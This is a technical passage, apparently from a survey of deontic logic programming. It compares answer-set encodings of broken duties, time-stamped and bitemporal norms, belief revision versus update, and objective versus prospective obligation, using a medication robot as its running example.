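Suppose the robot in the medication program has given the drug to an allergic patient, and the fact base now contains the entry "given". A programmer might think it pointless to forbid a dose that the patient has already swallowed, and add a condition to the prohibition:

```
forbidden(give) :- allergic, not desensitised, not given.
```

The program no longer derives the prohibition when its facts are "prescribed", "allergic" and "given". The permission rule therefore applies again, and the duty to call the nurse disappears because it depended on the prohibition. The record shows no breach, the robot may give a second dose, and it need not tell anyone about the first.

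To repair this, the programmer can restore the original prohibition and add two rules:

```
violated(give)   :- forbidden(give), given.
obliged(monitor) :- violated(give).
```

Now "given" removes neither the prohibition nor the duty to call the nurse, and the robot acquires a contrary-to-duty obligation to monitor the patient for a reaction.

A designer can look for this error in the dependency graph. In the faulty version, a negative arrow leads from the prohibition to "given", so recording the forbidden act can remove the prohibition. The graph should have no negative path from a duty to a fact that records its violation.

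### When a duty and its breach exclude each other

In two of the published answer-set encodings, a duty and its breach cannot occur in the same answer set. Gupta and colleagues write Jones's duty to go as the constraint ":- not go", which rejects every answer set that lacks "go". Adding the fact "-go" leaves no answer set, because "go" and "-go" cannot occur together. The program then gives no usable verdict on anything, including whether Jones should tell his neighbours.

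Gupta and colleagues therefore add an escape clause. Their program for the paradox is:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

They let the solver assume "tell", "-tell", "go" or "-go" where the rules leave the matter open. The top line is an odd cycle that rejects any answer set with neither "go" nor "-go". Since the program contains "-go", its only answer set is {-go, -tell}. This answer set gives the right advice about telling the neighbours without a contradiction, but it does not show that Jones ought to have gone. Gupta and colleagues describe the violated obligation as dropped and think a human would drop it too.

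The program fails to represent the duty to go even before that duty is broken. Without the fact "-go", it has two answer sets, {go, tell} and {-go, -tell}, and does not rank going above staying. The same translation expresses a duty *not* to go as "go :- not -go, not go", which rejects exactly the same answer sets as the rule for the duty to go, so the encoding cannot distinguish a duty to go from a duty to stay at home.

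In the asparagus example, they let the fact "asparagus" cancel the ban on eating with one's fingers, just as they let "-go" cancel Jones's duty. This is correct for the diner, who has broken no rule, but not for Jones.

Giving the escape clause its own name helps to some extent. In a longer example about a borrowed car, the program derives the clause "fail_to_return_car" if the car is a wreck, and the answer set then records the failure. But the programmer has to list such causes in advance. If the borrower simply keeps the car, which is the plainest kind of breach, no listed cause applies and the program has no answer set to record it.

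Gupta and colleagues see it as an advantage that they need no special symbol for a violation. They object to Alan Anderson's 1950s definition of obligation, which used a symbol for a sanction, because a duty to be kind to strangers carries no sanction. That is a fair objection to Anderson's definition, but a program can record a breach without attaching a punishment.

Hatschka and colleagues avoid the collapse by using weak constraints. A weak constraint does not reject an answer set but adds a cost to it, and the solver returns the answer sets with the lowest cost. Costs have levels, and the solver minimises those at higher levels first. Under this method, with full words for the predicates, Jones's norms become:

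```
:~ -obliged(go). [1:2]
:~ done(go), -obliged(tell). [1:2]
:~ -done(go), -forbidden(tell). [1:2]
```

Each line adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 if its conditions hold. Fixed core rules generate candidate answer sets that differ in which actions are obligatory, forbidden and done. The core also adds a penalty of 1 at level 1 for every duty or prohibition, so that the solver doesn't add unnecessary ones. Before the breach, the best answer set contains the duties to go and to tell, and has no penalty at level 2.

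When "-done(go)" is added, the solver must drop the duty to go, because the core rejects any answer set in which an obligatory action is not done. The best answer set contains the ban on telling the neighbours but no duty to go, and it has a penalty of 1 at level 2. If illness were a recognised exception, the programmer would add "not ill" to the top line, and Jones's illness would reduce the penalty to 0. Only the penalty therefore distinguishes a breach from an exception, and a system that stores the answer set alone loses that distinction.

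A cost can also arise without a breach. In another of their examples, Plato's dilemma, an agent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but a child needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child has a higher level, so the answer set contains that duty and drops the one to the friend, at a cost of 1. An agent who skips dinner for no reason incurs the same cost at the same level, so an auditor who sees only the cost cannot tell whether the agent broke the promise or a stronger duty outweighed it.

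Weak constraints handle repeated wrongdoing better. If Jones stays at home and tells his neighbours that he is coming, the solver still finds an answer set, now with a penalty of 2, whereas the program by Gupta and colleagues has none. Hatschka and colleagues say that a main limitation of their method is the size of the programs, because complicated norms need many rules. The method also makes all duties comparable, because each has a weight and a level.

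### Keeping the duty and recording the breach

A program can keep a broken duty if it treats what someone ought to do and what they did as separate statements. *Deontic ASP* (Cabalar, 2022) gives each action p three atoms: p means that there is evidence somebody did it, Op that it is obligatory, and Fp that it is forbidden. Each can take strong negation, written ∼, so ∼p means that there is evidence nobody did it. Because ∼p does not contradict Op, the program can hold both when a duty is broken. *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre) builds a logic on such atoms and shows that every theory in it reduces to an answer set program. *deolingo* (Cabalar and Moar) provides a solver for this logic.

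With these atoms, one can write Chisholm's norms as follows:

```
O go.
O tell :- O go, not ∼go.
F tell :- ∼go.
```

Before the breach, the program derives the duties to go and to tell. Adding "∼go" removes the duty to tell and creates a ban on telling, but the duty to go remains. The atoms "O go" and "∼go" together record the breach. The "not" belongs in the rule for telling because only the duty to tell depends on the assumption that Jones goes. An exception such as illness would belong in the top rule, where it would remove the duty to go.

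Gupta and colleagues prefer their own encoding because it maps the deontic operators directly onto the solver's two negations, while Cabalar and colleagues add extra predicates for the operators. But those predicates allow a duty and its breach to occur together. They also let Op and Fp coexist in some cases, and an agent then needs another way to choose.

Tummala and Inclezan's *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* likewise keeps the duty in force but lets an agent violate it for a penalty. It extends the policy language AOPL by separating whether a rule applies from whether the agent complies with it. Exceptions and preferences affect only whether the rule applies. An agent can violate even a strict rule, which has no exceptions.

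In Tummala and Inclezan's traffic example, one rule obliges a self-driving car to stop when pedestrians are crossing. If a plan has the car drive on, the program still derives the obligation to stop at that moment and adds 3 penalty points. Every rule has a label, so the output shows which one the car violated. Tummala and Inclezan argue that this would be difficult with soft constraints, which include weak constraints.

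Penalties also help the agent choose between plans that break rules. An earlier version of the framework had an emergency mode that ignored the policy and chose the shortest plan. That mode treated two routes through a no-entry street as equally good, although one also involved driving at 65 mph where the limit was 45. On the new scale, the faster route gets 6 penalty points and the slower one gets 3.

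Driving on while pedestrians cross carries a penalty of 3, the same as entering a no-entry street. Tummala and Inclezan use this scale only as an illustration and refine it to prevent harm to people. A penalty doesn't oblige the agent to put anything right, so a policy-writer who wants the car to stop and help after an accident has to add a contrary-to-duty rule.

The encodings give different results depending on whether Jones has an excuse for staying at home:

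| Encoding | Before Jones decides | Jones stays at home without an excuse | Jones stays at home with an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints with escape clauses (Gupta and colleagues) | either choice allowed | no duty to go | no duty to go |
| Weak constraints (Hatschka and colleagues) | duty to go | no duty to go, cost of 1 | no duty to go, no cost |
| Separate atoms (Cabalar and colleagues) | duty to go | duty to go, with evidence that he did not | no duty to go |
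| AOPL with penalties (Tummala and Inclezan) | duty to go | duty to go, with penalty points | no duty to go, no points |

### An allergy recorded before or after the dose

The repaired medication program keeps the prohibition after a breach, but it does not account for the order of events. If a clerk records the allergy at 8:00 and the robot gives the drug at 9:00, the program derives the prohibition at 8:00. At 9:00, the entry "given" adds the violation and the duty to monitor the patient.

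Suppose the robot gives the drug at nine and the clerk records the allergy at ten. At nine the program still derives the permission. At ten the entry "allergic" withdraws the permission, and the program derives the prohibition, the violation and the duties to call the nurse and monitor the patient. The final facts are the same in both cases, so the final verdicts are too.

This is the right result for the duty to monitor, since the patient needs watching no matter when the clerk made the entry. But "violated(give)" does not show whether the program could derive the prohibition when the robot acted. Judging whether a robot without the entry did anything wrong also requires the times of the entry and the action.

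Exceptions need times as well. If someone adds "desensitised" after the dose, the program withdraws the prohibition and, with it, the violation. This is correct if the patient had the treatment before the dose, because the prohibition then never applied. If the treatment came a week later, the program erases a real breach. A rule with times avoids both problems:

```
breach(T) :- given(T), recorded(allergic,R), R <= T,
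             not desensitised(T).
```

T is the time of the dose, R is when the clerk recorded the allergy, and "desensitised(T)" means that the patient was desensitised at time T. The rule derives a breach if the clerk recorded the allergy at eight, but not if the clerk recorded it at ten. A later treatment cannot remove the breach.

Hatschka and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tested their method on the video game Pac-Man. In one version, Pac-Man must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and he has to stop for one move after eating any ghost. Eating the orange ghost first breaks the rule and creates the exception to it. If the exception took effect immediately, eating the orange ghost first would never count as a violation, so their software applies the exception only to later moves. Pac-Man ate an average of 0.043 orange ghosts per game under this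 rule, compared with 0.018 when the rules forbade eating ghosts altogether.

Using separate software to carry the exception forward works for a game, but then the rules themselves don't show when the exception starts. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues instead combine the logic of Cabalar and colleagues with a temporal version of answer set programming, so the program can reason about norms over time.

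## Was the earlier permission a mistake?

Suppose that on Monday the medication program permits the robot to give the drug, but by Friday it no longer does. Whether Monday's permission was wrong depends on why the verdict changed. In some cases it also depends on whether duties follow from the facts or from the agent's evidence, which philosophers dispute.

### Four causes of a reversal

When a clerk adds "allergic" on Friday, the program derives the prohibition. But the drug may have been safe for the patient on Monday, because people can develop an allergy to a drug they used to tolerate.

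The patient may instead have been allergic all along, and a test on Friday revealed it. The clerk adds the same fact and the program derives the same verdicts, but the drug would already have been dangerous on Monday.

The robot may also have confused the patient with a neighbour called Smith and read Smith's record on Monday. Smith has a prescription and the patient does not, so correcting the error removes "prescribed" from the fact base. If the patient has no recorded allergy either, the verdict becomes undetermined. Monday's record was true of Smith, and the robot was wrong only about who was in the bed, but the medication program has no statement identifying the person in the bed. If a programmer writes the facts as "prescribed(smith)" and "in_bed(smith)", staff can replace the second without changing Smith's record.

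Finally, the hospital may have changed its rules. Suppose the fact base contains "prescribed", "allergic" and "desensitised", which together yield a permission. On Friday the hospital strikes out the exception for desensitised patients:

```
forbidden(give) :- allergic.
```

The program now forbids the drug, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient and the patient's condition is the same.

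### Updating and revising

A new allergy calls for an update to the knowledge base, while a newly discovered old allergy or a patient mix-up calls for a revision. Katsuno and Mendelzon gave the standard account of this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter of a 1992 volume edited by Gärdenfors. An update records a change in the world, such as someone getting a 5% pay rise or a robot moving something. A revision adds new information about a world that has stayed the same.

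Revising and updating can lead to different conclusions from the same new statement. Suppose a nurse knows that the patient has taken exactly one of two drugs, A and B. If a blood test then finds A, the nurse should revise, and can conclude that the patient has not taken B. If the robot instead gives the patient A, the nurse should update, and cannot rule out B, because the patient may have taken it earlier.

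In Katsuno and Mendelzon's account, an update changes each possible situation separately, as little as possible, and keeps all the results. A revision takes the situations that fit the new information and keeps those closest to the old beliefs as a whole. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the usual postulates for revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, must change drastically to describe updates. One of these postulates is that new information consistent with the old beliefs is simply added to them. That would let the nurse infer that the patient has not taken B, even when the robot has just administered A.

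A logic program can make the same dangerous inference. A programmer might represent the nurse's knowledge with two rules:

```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
```

The program has two answer sets, {a} and {b}, where a means the patient took drug A and b means the patient took drug B. Adding the fact a leaves only {a}, whether a test found drug A or the robot gave it. If another rule forbids combining a third drug with B, it no longer applies, and the robot may give the third drug. The programmer can avoid this by attaching a time to each statement, so that adding "taken(a,friday)" leaves open whether the patient took B on Monday.

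The robot still has to know which operation to perform, and the message "allergic" looks the same in both cases. Some messages call for both operations. If a nurse reports that the patient reacted badly to a dose, the reaction is a change, but it is also evidence of an allergy that may have existed before the dose. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) adds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on several strong assumptions, which may limit its use in AI.

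### Two times for every fact

A database can keep a new allergy apart from an old one by storing two times with each entry: when the fact began to hold and when somebody recorded it. Database designers call such a record bitemporal. The medication program can use one as follows:

```
holds(F,T,K)        :- entry(F,V,R), day(T), day(K), V <= T, R <= K.
forbidden(give,T,K) :- holds(allergic,T,K), not holds(desensitised,T,K).
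permitted(give,T,K) :- holds(prescribed,T,K), not forbidden(give,T,K).
```

An entry contains a fact F, the day V from which it held, and the day R on which somebody recorded it. The program judges a dose given on day T by the records of day K. If Monday is day 1, an allergy that began on Friday and was recorded that day appears as "entry(allergic,5,5)", and one that began before Monday but was recorded on Friday appears as "entry(allergic,0,5)".

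With either entry, the program derives "permitted(give,1,1)", which means that Monday's dose was permitted according to Monday's records. It derives "permitted(give,1,5)" only if the allergy is new, because otherwise Friday's records show that the patient was already allergic on Monday. To handle the mix-up, the record must also include the day on which somebody struck out a wrong entry, so that the program can ignore the entry from that day on.

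This works only if somebody knows when the fact became true. If the form requires a date and the clerk enters the day of the test, the program will wrongly treat an old allergy as new and conclude that Monday's permission was correct.

### Abrogating and annulling a rule

Changes to rules raise the same problem. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) models two ways of removing a norm, which lawyers call annulment and abrogation. Annulment applies *ex tunc* ("from then") and cancels all the norm's effects, including past ones. Abrogation usually applies *ex nunc* ("from now") and leaves earlier effects in place.

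In one example, a norm in force in 2006 classes anyone who earns less than 5,000 euros a year as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007, new norms lower the threshold to 3,000 euros and give needy people medical aid. If lawmakers annul the old definition with effect from 2006, a tenant who earns 4,000 euros loses the right to the house. If they abrogate it, jurists may argue that the tenant keeps the house but cannot use the old status to claim medical aid.

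Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model these changes using belief revision, without any reference to time. One method replaced a theory with a list of its conclusions and then deleted the unwanted ones. They tested it on a norm that people with high incomes pay the top tax rate. When they withdrew the fact that a particular person had a high income, they were left with a rule that everyone pays the top rate, so correcting the evidence in one case had changed the legislation. If a hospital used this method, correcting a patient mix-up could likewise create a new drug policy.

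The other attempts changed the rules directly. Adding a defeater blocked a norm's effects but left the norm in the system. Deleting the norm worked for annulment, but for abrogation it also deleted effects that should have survived.

They therefore proposed two time lines, one running across successive versions of the legal system and one inside each version. A retroactive change leaves the earlier versions as they were and alters the current version's rules for earlier dates. In Governatori and Rotolo's tax example, a rule in force from 1 January sets a rate of 50% for incomes above $100,000, and an amendment on 15 February lowers it to 30%. An employee who files on 20 January faces the 50% rate, and one who files after the amendment faces 30%.

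To annul a norm, the system also has to trace which conclusions depended on it. In one of their examples, a norm yields b, which helps yield d, which yields e, but a separate norm also yields e from an unrelated fact. Annulling the first norm removes b and d but leaves e, because the separate norm still supports it. Under abrogation, by contrast, conclusions the system has already reached can carry over into the new version.

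Rotolo (2010) found in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* that, under some restrictions, methods without time lines can capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation. Maranhão and colleagues (2022) survey this research and combine belief revision with input/output logic, which keeps norms separate from the obligations they produce.

If the hospital abrogates its exception for desensitised patients on Friday, Monday's dose remains permitted. If it annuls the exception, the current rules class that dose as forbidden. These are the verdicts for each cause:

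| Cause of the reversal | Monday's dose, judged on Monday | Monday's dose, judged on Friday | Friday's dose, judged on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| New allergy | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Old allergy, newly discovered | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Patient mix-up | permitted | undetermined | undetermined |
| Exception abrogated | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Exception annulled | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

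An annulled exception and an old allergy produce the same row, but they are different kinds of error. The allergy could have harmed the patient on Monday whether or not anybody knew about it. In the case of the annulled exception, the robot broke no rule on Monday because no rule then prohibited the dose. The hospital may have good reason to annul the exception, perhaps because it conflicted with national law, but the fault would be in the rule, not in how the robot applied it.

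#### Rules that users keep changing

When an agent takes its rules from its users, the rules can change at any time. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and after she has children, she requires it to share her health conditions with them.

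Their method records when the user stated each norm. A prohibition that covers everything a permission covers overrides the permission only if the user stated it later. A prohibition that is narrower, or that overlaps only in part, overrides the permission wherever both apply, regardless of order. Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions therefore creates an exception to her earlier ban on sharing her records. If she had stated the ban second, it would have cancelled the permission. In the medication program, however, the order in which facts arrive makes no difference.

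The method also needs a default for acts the user has not mentioned. For sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, Olson and colleagues forbid anything the agent cannot prove permissible, using negation as failure. For harmless acts such as walking, they suggest permission as the default.

Olson and colleagues built the method into a chatbot called SocialBot, which answered the test question correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues. In one dialogue, Plato, who likes juice and soda, tells the bot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot declines to answer. The permission also covers other listeners and the ban also covers other drinks, so neither falls entirely within the other, and the ban prevails where they overlap. The dialogues covered every type of conflict in the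 theory, but the only act involved was sharing preferences.

SocialBot works out what a user permits now. Time stamps alone can't settle whether something it disclosed on Monday was permitted then. If Karli forbids the disclosure on Friday, she may have changed her mind, or she may be spelling out what she wanted all along. Ignoring every norm with a later time stamp would treat her changes as abrogations in both cases. Olson and colleagues distinguish what people state from what they believe, and the agent can only estimate their beliefs. The time stamp shows when Karli spoke but not when she began to want this, just as an allergy entry with no starting date doesn't show when the allergy began.

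### Objective, subjective and prospective duties

If the patient was allergic all along, the table contains two verdicts on Monday's dose. Moral philosophers disagree about which kind of verdict determines what an agent ought to do. On the objective view, duties depend on all the facts, known and unknown, so the permission was false from the start. On the subjective view, duties depend on what the agent believes, and on the prospective view, they depend on the evidence available at the time. On either of the last two views, the permission could have been true on Monday and become false only when the evidence changed.

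Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case is the standard objection to the objective view. In a version discussed by Michael Zimmerman, a doctor has to treat a minor ailment with one of three drugs. Drug B would partially cure the patient. One of drugs A and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell from the evidence which is which.

Suppose a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100,000. If A and C are equally likely to be the lethal drug, each has an expected value of −49,975, so the doctor should clearly give B. Yet the doctor knows that B is not the best drug in light of all the facts, since one of A and C would do better.

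Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses this to argue for the prospective view. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be overall morally wrong, and a conscientious doctor would give B. If the objective view were true, she would know that giving B was wrong, so Zimmerman concludes that the objective view is false.

Objectivists reject the premise about conscientious people. *The Zimmerman-Graham Debate on Objectivism versus Prospectivism* examines the position of Peter Graham, who argues that a conscientious person balances fulfilling her obligations against avoiding the worst wrongs. She may therefore choose B, a small wrong, to avoid risking a terrible one. A review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, offers objectivists an explanation of why the premise seems so plausible. Conscientious people normally avoid acts they know to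 be wrong because they can usually identify a permissible one, but they cannot identify one in Jackson's case. Zimmerman replies that Graham's position differs from the prospective view only in terminology.

*Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* argues against the same premise with a case of uncertainty about morality itself. Someone torn between two moral theories has three options. The first is acceptable under one theory but gravely wrong under the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is a minor wrong under both. Choosing the third option seems reasonable, even though it is certain to be wrong. If so, a conscientious person can knowingly do wrong, and Zimmerman's argument fails.

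Graham's reply preserves the objective view, but the doctor can no longer choose a drug just by asking which act is obligatory. She also has to weigh how bad each possible wrong would be and how likely it is, which are the considerations that the prospective view uses. The two views then lead to the same decision about what a robot should do next. They still differ on whether that act was right, which matters to anyone reviewing it later.

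### The miners and their adviser

The best argument against tying duties to the agent's own information comes from advice. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss it in *Ifs and Oughts* using a case from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

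| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | all saved | all drown |
| Block shaft B | all drown | all saved |
| Block neither | one drowns | one drowns |

If the two locations are equally likely, five people die on average if the rescuers block one shaft, and one dies if they block neither, so they ought to block neither. As in the drug case, they know this is not the best choice in light of all the facts.

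G. E. Moore defended the objective view by arguing that people can be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably the best act. This does not help here, because the rescuers are certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best act. Kolodny and MacFarlane also doubt the defence itself. On an empty country road, speeding through a blind junction is probably the best act in light of all the facts, but nobody ought to do it. The objective view ranks the outcomes but does not account for how much worse a collision is than a short delay.

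Suppose the rescuers say they ought to block neither shaft, and an adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells them, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to be disagreeing with them, and to be right. But if "ought" refers to what is best given the rescuers' own knowledge, the rescuers were right and the adviser is mistaken. A defender of that view might respond that the advice becomes true because it gives the rescuers new evidence. That response fails if the rescuers distrust the adviser, and it does not explain why the adviser says "No".

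Distinguishing an objective sense of "ought" from a subjective one isn't enough either, because the rescuers and the adviser would then be talking past each other. Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe a second adviser, who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better. This adviser sees that leaving both shafts open would save everyone or drown everyone, depending on where the miners are, whereas blocking A would guarantee that nine survive. The adviser's claim "You ought to block A" is relative neither to all the facts nor to the rescuers' evidence, so it would need a third sense of "ought", and further cases would need more.

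A more flexible theory lets the context determine whose evidence counts. But good advice can come from anyone, including physicists running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft who happen to hear the miners. If every possible adviser's evidence counts, the rescuers can no longer work out what they ought to do.

The rescuers accept that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this conclusion by denying that modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", is always valid. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the underlying idea by saying that, relative to what the rescuers know, they ought to block neither shaft, but relative to that information plus the assumption that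 the miners are in A, they ought to block A.

### Which "ought" does a program derive?

Logic programs can fall into the miners' paradox, because applying a rule is a form of modus ponens. Here is the case as a program:

```
in_a :- not in_b.
in_b :- not in_a.
obliged(block_a)   :- in_a.
obliged(block_b)   :- in_b.
obliged(block_one) :- obliged(block_a).
obliged(block_one) :- obliged(block_b).
```

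One answer set puts the miners in A and the other puts them in B, but both contain the duty to block one of the shafts. Cautious reasoning therefore wrongly derives that duty, while the well-founded semantics leaves it unknown. Reasoning by cases is harmless when an agent can fulfil the duty without knowing which case holds, as with a duty to inform a patient's family after either of two treatments. It fails here because the rescuers would have to guess which shaft to block.

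To get the right answer, the programmer needs a rule about the rescuers' ignorance:

```
obliged(block_neither) :- not known(in_a), not known(in_b).
```

The programmer also has to make the duty to block A depend on "known(in_a)" and the duty to block B depend on "known(in_b)". If the adviser then reports that the miners are in A, the program replaces the duty to block neither with a duty to block A.

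The medication program has no such rule. It derives "permitted(give)" from "not forbidden(give)" by checking only the fact base, so the result depends on the information the robot has. If the patient was already allergic on Monday, that day's permission was false on the 1988 reading of "not" and true on the 1991 reading.

Neither reading gives the prospective view, because the program doesn't account for how strong the evidence is. Suppose one hospital tests every patient for the allergy on admission, while another tests nobody. A missing entry is good evidence that a patient isn't allergic in the first hospital and almost none in the second, but the program derives the same permission in both. On the prospective view, the robot in the second hospital may well have been wrong to rely on that permission, even if the patient turns out not to be allergic. So the program's permission matches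 the prospective view only where the hospital's procedures justify treating a missing entry as a "no".

### Norms about what the agent believes

Another approach is to mention the agent's beliefs in the norms themselves. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, developed a logic for this purpose ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). In their example, an autonomous car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but there may be a cyclist on its right. They distinguish two prohibitions:

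- F(r | B c): moving right (r) is forbidden if the car believes that there is a cyclist (c);
- F(r | B̂ c): moving right is forbidden if the car cannot rule out a cyclist.

If the car does not know whether a cyclist is there, only the second prohibition applies. The logic also distinguishes between being subject to a norm and believing that one is. A car that has never learned of the second prohibition is still forbidden to move right, but does not believe that it is. A robot would be in the same position if its hospital changed a rule without telling it.

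Engesser and Ciabattoni then compare norms about facts with norms about beliefs. In the version about facts, the car must move right if an emergency vehicle approaches, with a penalty of 1 for breaking this norm, and must not move right if there is a cyclist, with a penalty of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist. Judging by its own beliefs, it assumes the worst case, in which the penalty is 2 for moving and 1 for staying, so it stays. If there is no cyclist, moving would have brought no penalty, so the subjectively best choice was objectively wrong.

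In the second version, the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. The penalty for breaking either norm is 1. Staying now incurs no penalty from either perspective, even if the lane is empty. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives always agree if the agent's beliefs are true and settle every point relevant to the norms.

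This agreement does not settle the philosophical dispute, because the new norms have changed what counts as a violation. Under the old norms, an empty lane was a reason to move. The new norms depend only on what the car believes about the lane, so it no longer matters whether the lane is actually empty or has a cyclist in it. If the car wrongly believes that the lane is clear, moves right and hits somebody, it has broken neither of the new norms, even from the objective perspective.

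Their worst-case rule also differs from the prospective view, although under both the doctor should choose B in the drug case when the evidence is evenly balanced. With the numbers above, the doctor should switch to A under the prospective view once the chance that A is lethal falls below about one in 10,000, but under the worst-case rule should choose B as long as A might be lethal. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possibilities because the possibilities may not be equally likely, and their logic has no probabilities to weight them.

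In the medication program, the cautious prohibition would look like this:

```
forbidden(give) :- not -allergic, not desensitised.
```

The robot may now give the drug only if the fact base records that the patient is not allergic or has been desensitised. With a blank record, it would have had no permission on Monday, and discovering an old allergy on Friday would not change that. But if a clerk had wrongly entered "-allergic", the program would have permitted the dose, and the permission would have been correct under this rule even though the dose endangered the patient. A hospital that adopts this rule therefore also needs norms for how staff and robots check their facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can express a duty to perform an action, such as asking the patient about allergies, but not a duty to hold a particular belief.

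## Could the rules be written so that no permission is ever withdrawn?

Rules can be written so that new facts never remove a permission, if the program permits an action only after someone has ruled out every exception to it. But such a program grants fewer permissions, and some of the additional refusals deprive people of things they need.

### Requiring proof that no exception applies

To rewrite the medication program this way, one replaces every "not" with strong negation and adds two rules for deriving that giving the drug is not forbidden:

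```
permitted(give)     :- prescribed, -forbidden(give).
-forbidden(give)    :- -allergic.
-forbidden(give)    :- desensitised.
forbidden(give)     :- allergic, -desensitised.
obliged(call_nurse) :- prescribed, forbidden(give), -nurse_told.
```

If the only fact is "prescribed", the program derives neither "forbidden(give)" nor "-forbidden(give)", so the verdict is undetermined. A robot that acts only on derived permissions withholds the drug until somebody records "-allergic" or "desensitised", just as the agent at the railroad crossing waits for a report that the track is clear.

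The new program also needs more facts before it can forbid an action. Adding "allergic" to "prescribed" leaves the verdict undetermined, because the prohibition now requires a record that the patient has not been desensitised.

Eiter and colleagues translate strong negation in a way that shows why added facts cannot remove the permission. They treat "-allergic" as an ordinary statement with a minus sign in its name, and add a constraint that "allergic" and "-allergic" cannot both hold. Apart from such constraints, the rewritten program contains no "not", so each new fact can only add conclusions.

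This guarantee covers additions to the fact base, but a correction can still withdraw a permission. If the fact base contains "-allergic" and a clerk adds "allergic", the constraints leave the program with no answer set until someone deletes one of the entries. If the clerk deletes "-allergic", the permission is withdrawn too.

The duty to call the nurse becomes awkward for the same reason. The robot has to record "-nurse_told" before the program derives the duty, and it has to delete that entry after calling, because adding a fact alone can't discharge the duty.

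A program can protect its permissions without giving up "not" altogether. The cautious prohibition described earlier does this by forbidding the drug unless the record rules out an allergy or shows a desensitisation. The permission then depends on each fact through two negations, so adding either fact cannot remove it. A new fact can instead remove the prohibition, which holds by default. This version also obliges the robot to call the nurse about every prescription for a patient with a blank record, which may be what the hospital wants.

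Security engineers look for a related property when users can choose what to disclose. In *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, Crampton and Morisset (2012) call a policy monotonic if leaving information out of a request never gets the requester a better decision. They note that XACML, a language for writing access control policies, lacks this property.

### Closing selected statements

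In *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information*, Gelfond (1994) argued that programmers should state the closed-world assumption for the predicates where they want it, rather than have it built into the meaning of every program.

For the medication program, one might add the closure rule "-p :- not p" for two of the facts:

```
-desensitised :- not desensitised.
-nurse_told   :- not nurse_told.
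```

"Allergic" has no such rule, so a missing allergy entry still means that nobody knows. The three versions of the program give these verdicts on giving the drug:

| Fact base | Original program | Strong negation throughout | Strong negation with two facts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed | permitted | undetermined | undetermined |
| prescribed, -allergic | permitted | permitted | permitted |
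| prescribed, allergic | forbidden | undetermined | forbidden |
| prescribed, allergic, desensitised | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The version with two closed facts differs from the original only when the allergy record is blank. Adding "nurse_told" still discharges the duty to call. No added fact can withdraw the permission, because the rules that lead to it never use "-desensitised" or "-nurse_told".

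According to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, the closed-world assumption requires the agent to know everything relevant. "Nurse_told" meets this standard if every message to the nurse goes through the robot's own log. "Desensitised" may not, since a patient could have had the treatment at another hospital. But if that entry is missing, the program forbids the drug and has the robot call the nurse, who can correct the record. Assuming that a missing allergy entry means no allergy is more dangerous, because if the assumption is wrong, an allergic patient gets the drug.

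A hospital could also close "allergic" only for patients it has tested:

```
-allergic :- tested, not allergic.
```

This gives tested patients their permissions without requiring a clerk to enter a negative result. It also brings back the original problem, because if the laboratory records "tested" in the morning and "allergic" in the afternoon, the program grants a permission and then withdraws it.

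### "Undetermined" as a verdict

A robot needs a rule for actions that the program neither permits nor forbids. Crampton and Morisset include a third decision, written ⊥, for requests that a policy neither allows nor denies. One of their operators turns ⊥ into a denial and leaves the other two decisions unchanged. Every request then gets a definite answer, but the output no longer distinguishes a patient with a known allergy from one whom nobody has asked about allergies. The denial may also become a permission when the missing fact arrives.

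Gelfond instead gives undetermined cases a consequence of their own. In his example, a college awards scholarships by these rules, where "gpa" stands for a student's grade average:

```
eligible  :- high_gpa.
eligible  :- minority, fair_gpa.
-eligible :- -fair_gpa, -high_gpa.
interview :- not eligible, not -eligible.
```

Ann is a student whose grades are fair but not high, and the database does not show whether she belongs to a minority. The program derives neither "eligible" nor "-eligible", so it derives that the committee should interview her. If someone then records that she belongs to a minority, she becomes eligible and the interview is no longer necessary. Only the interview rule contains "not", so new facts can cancel an interview but never a student's eligibility.

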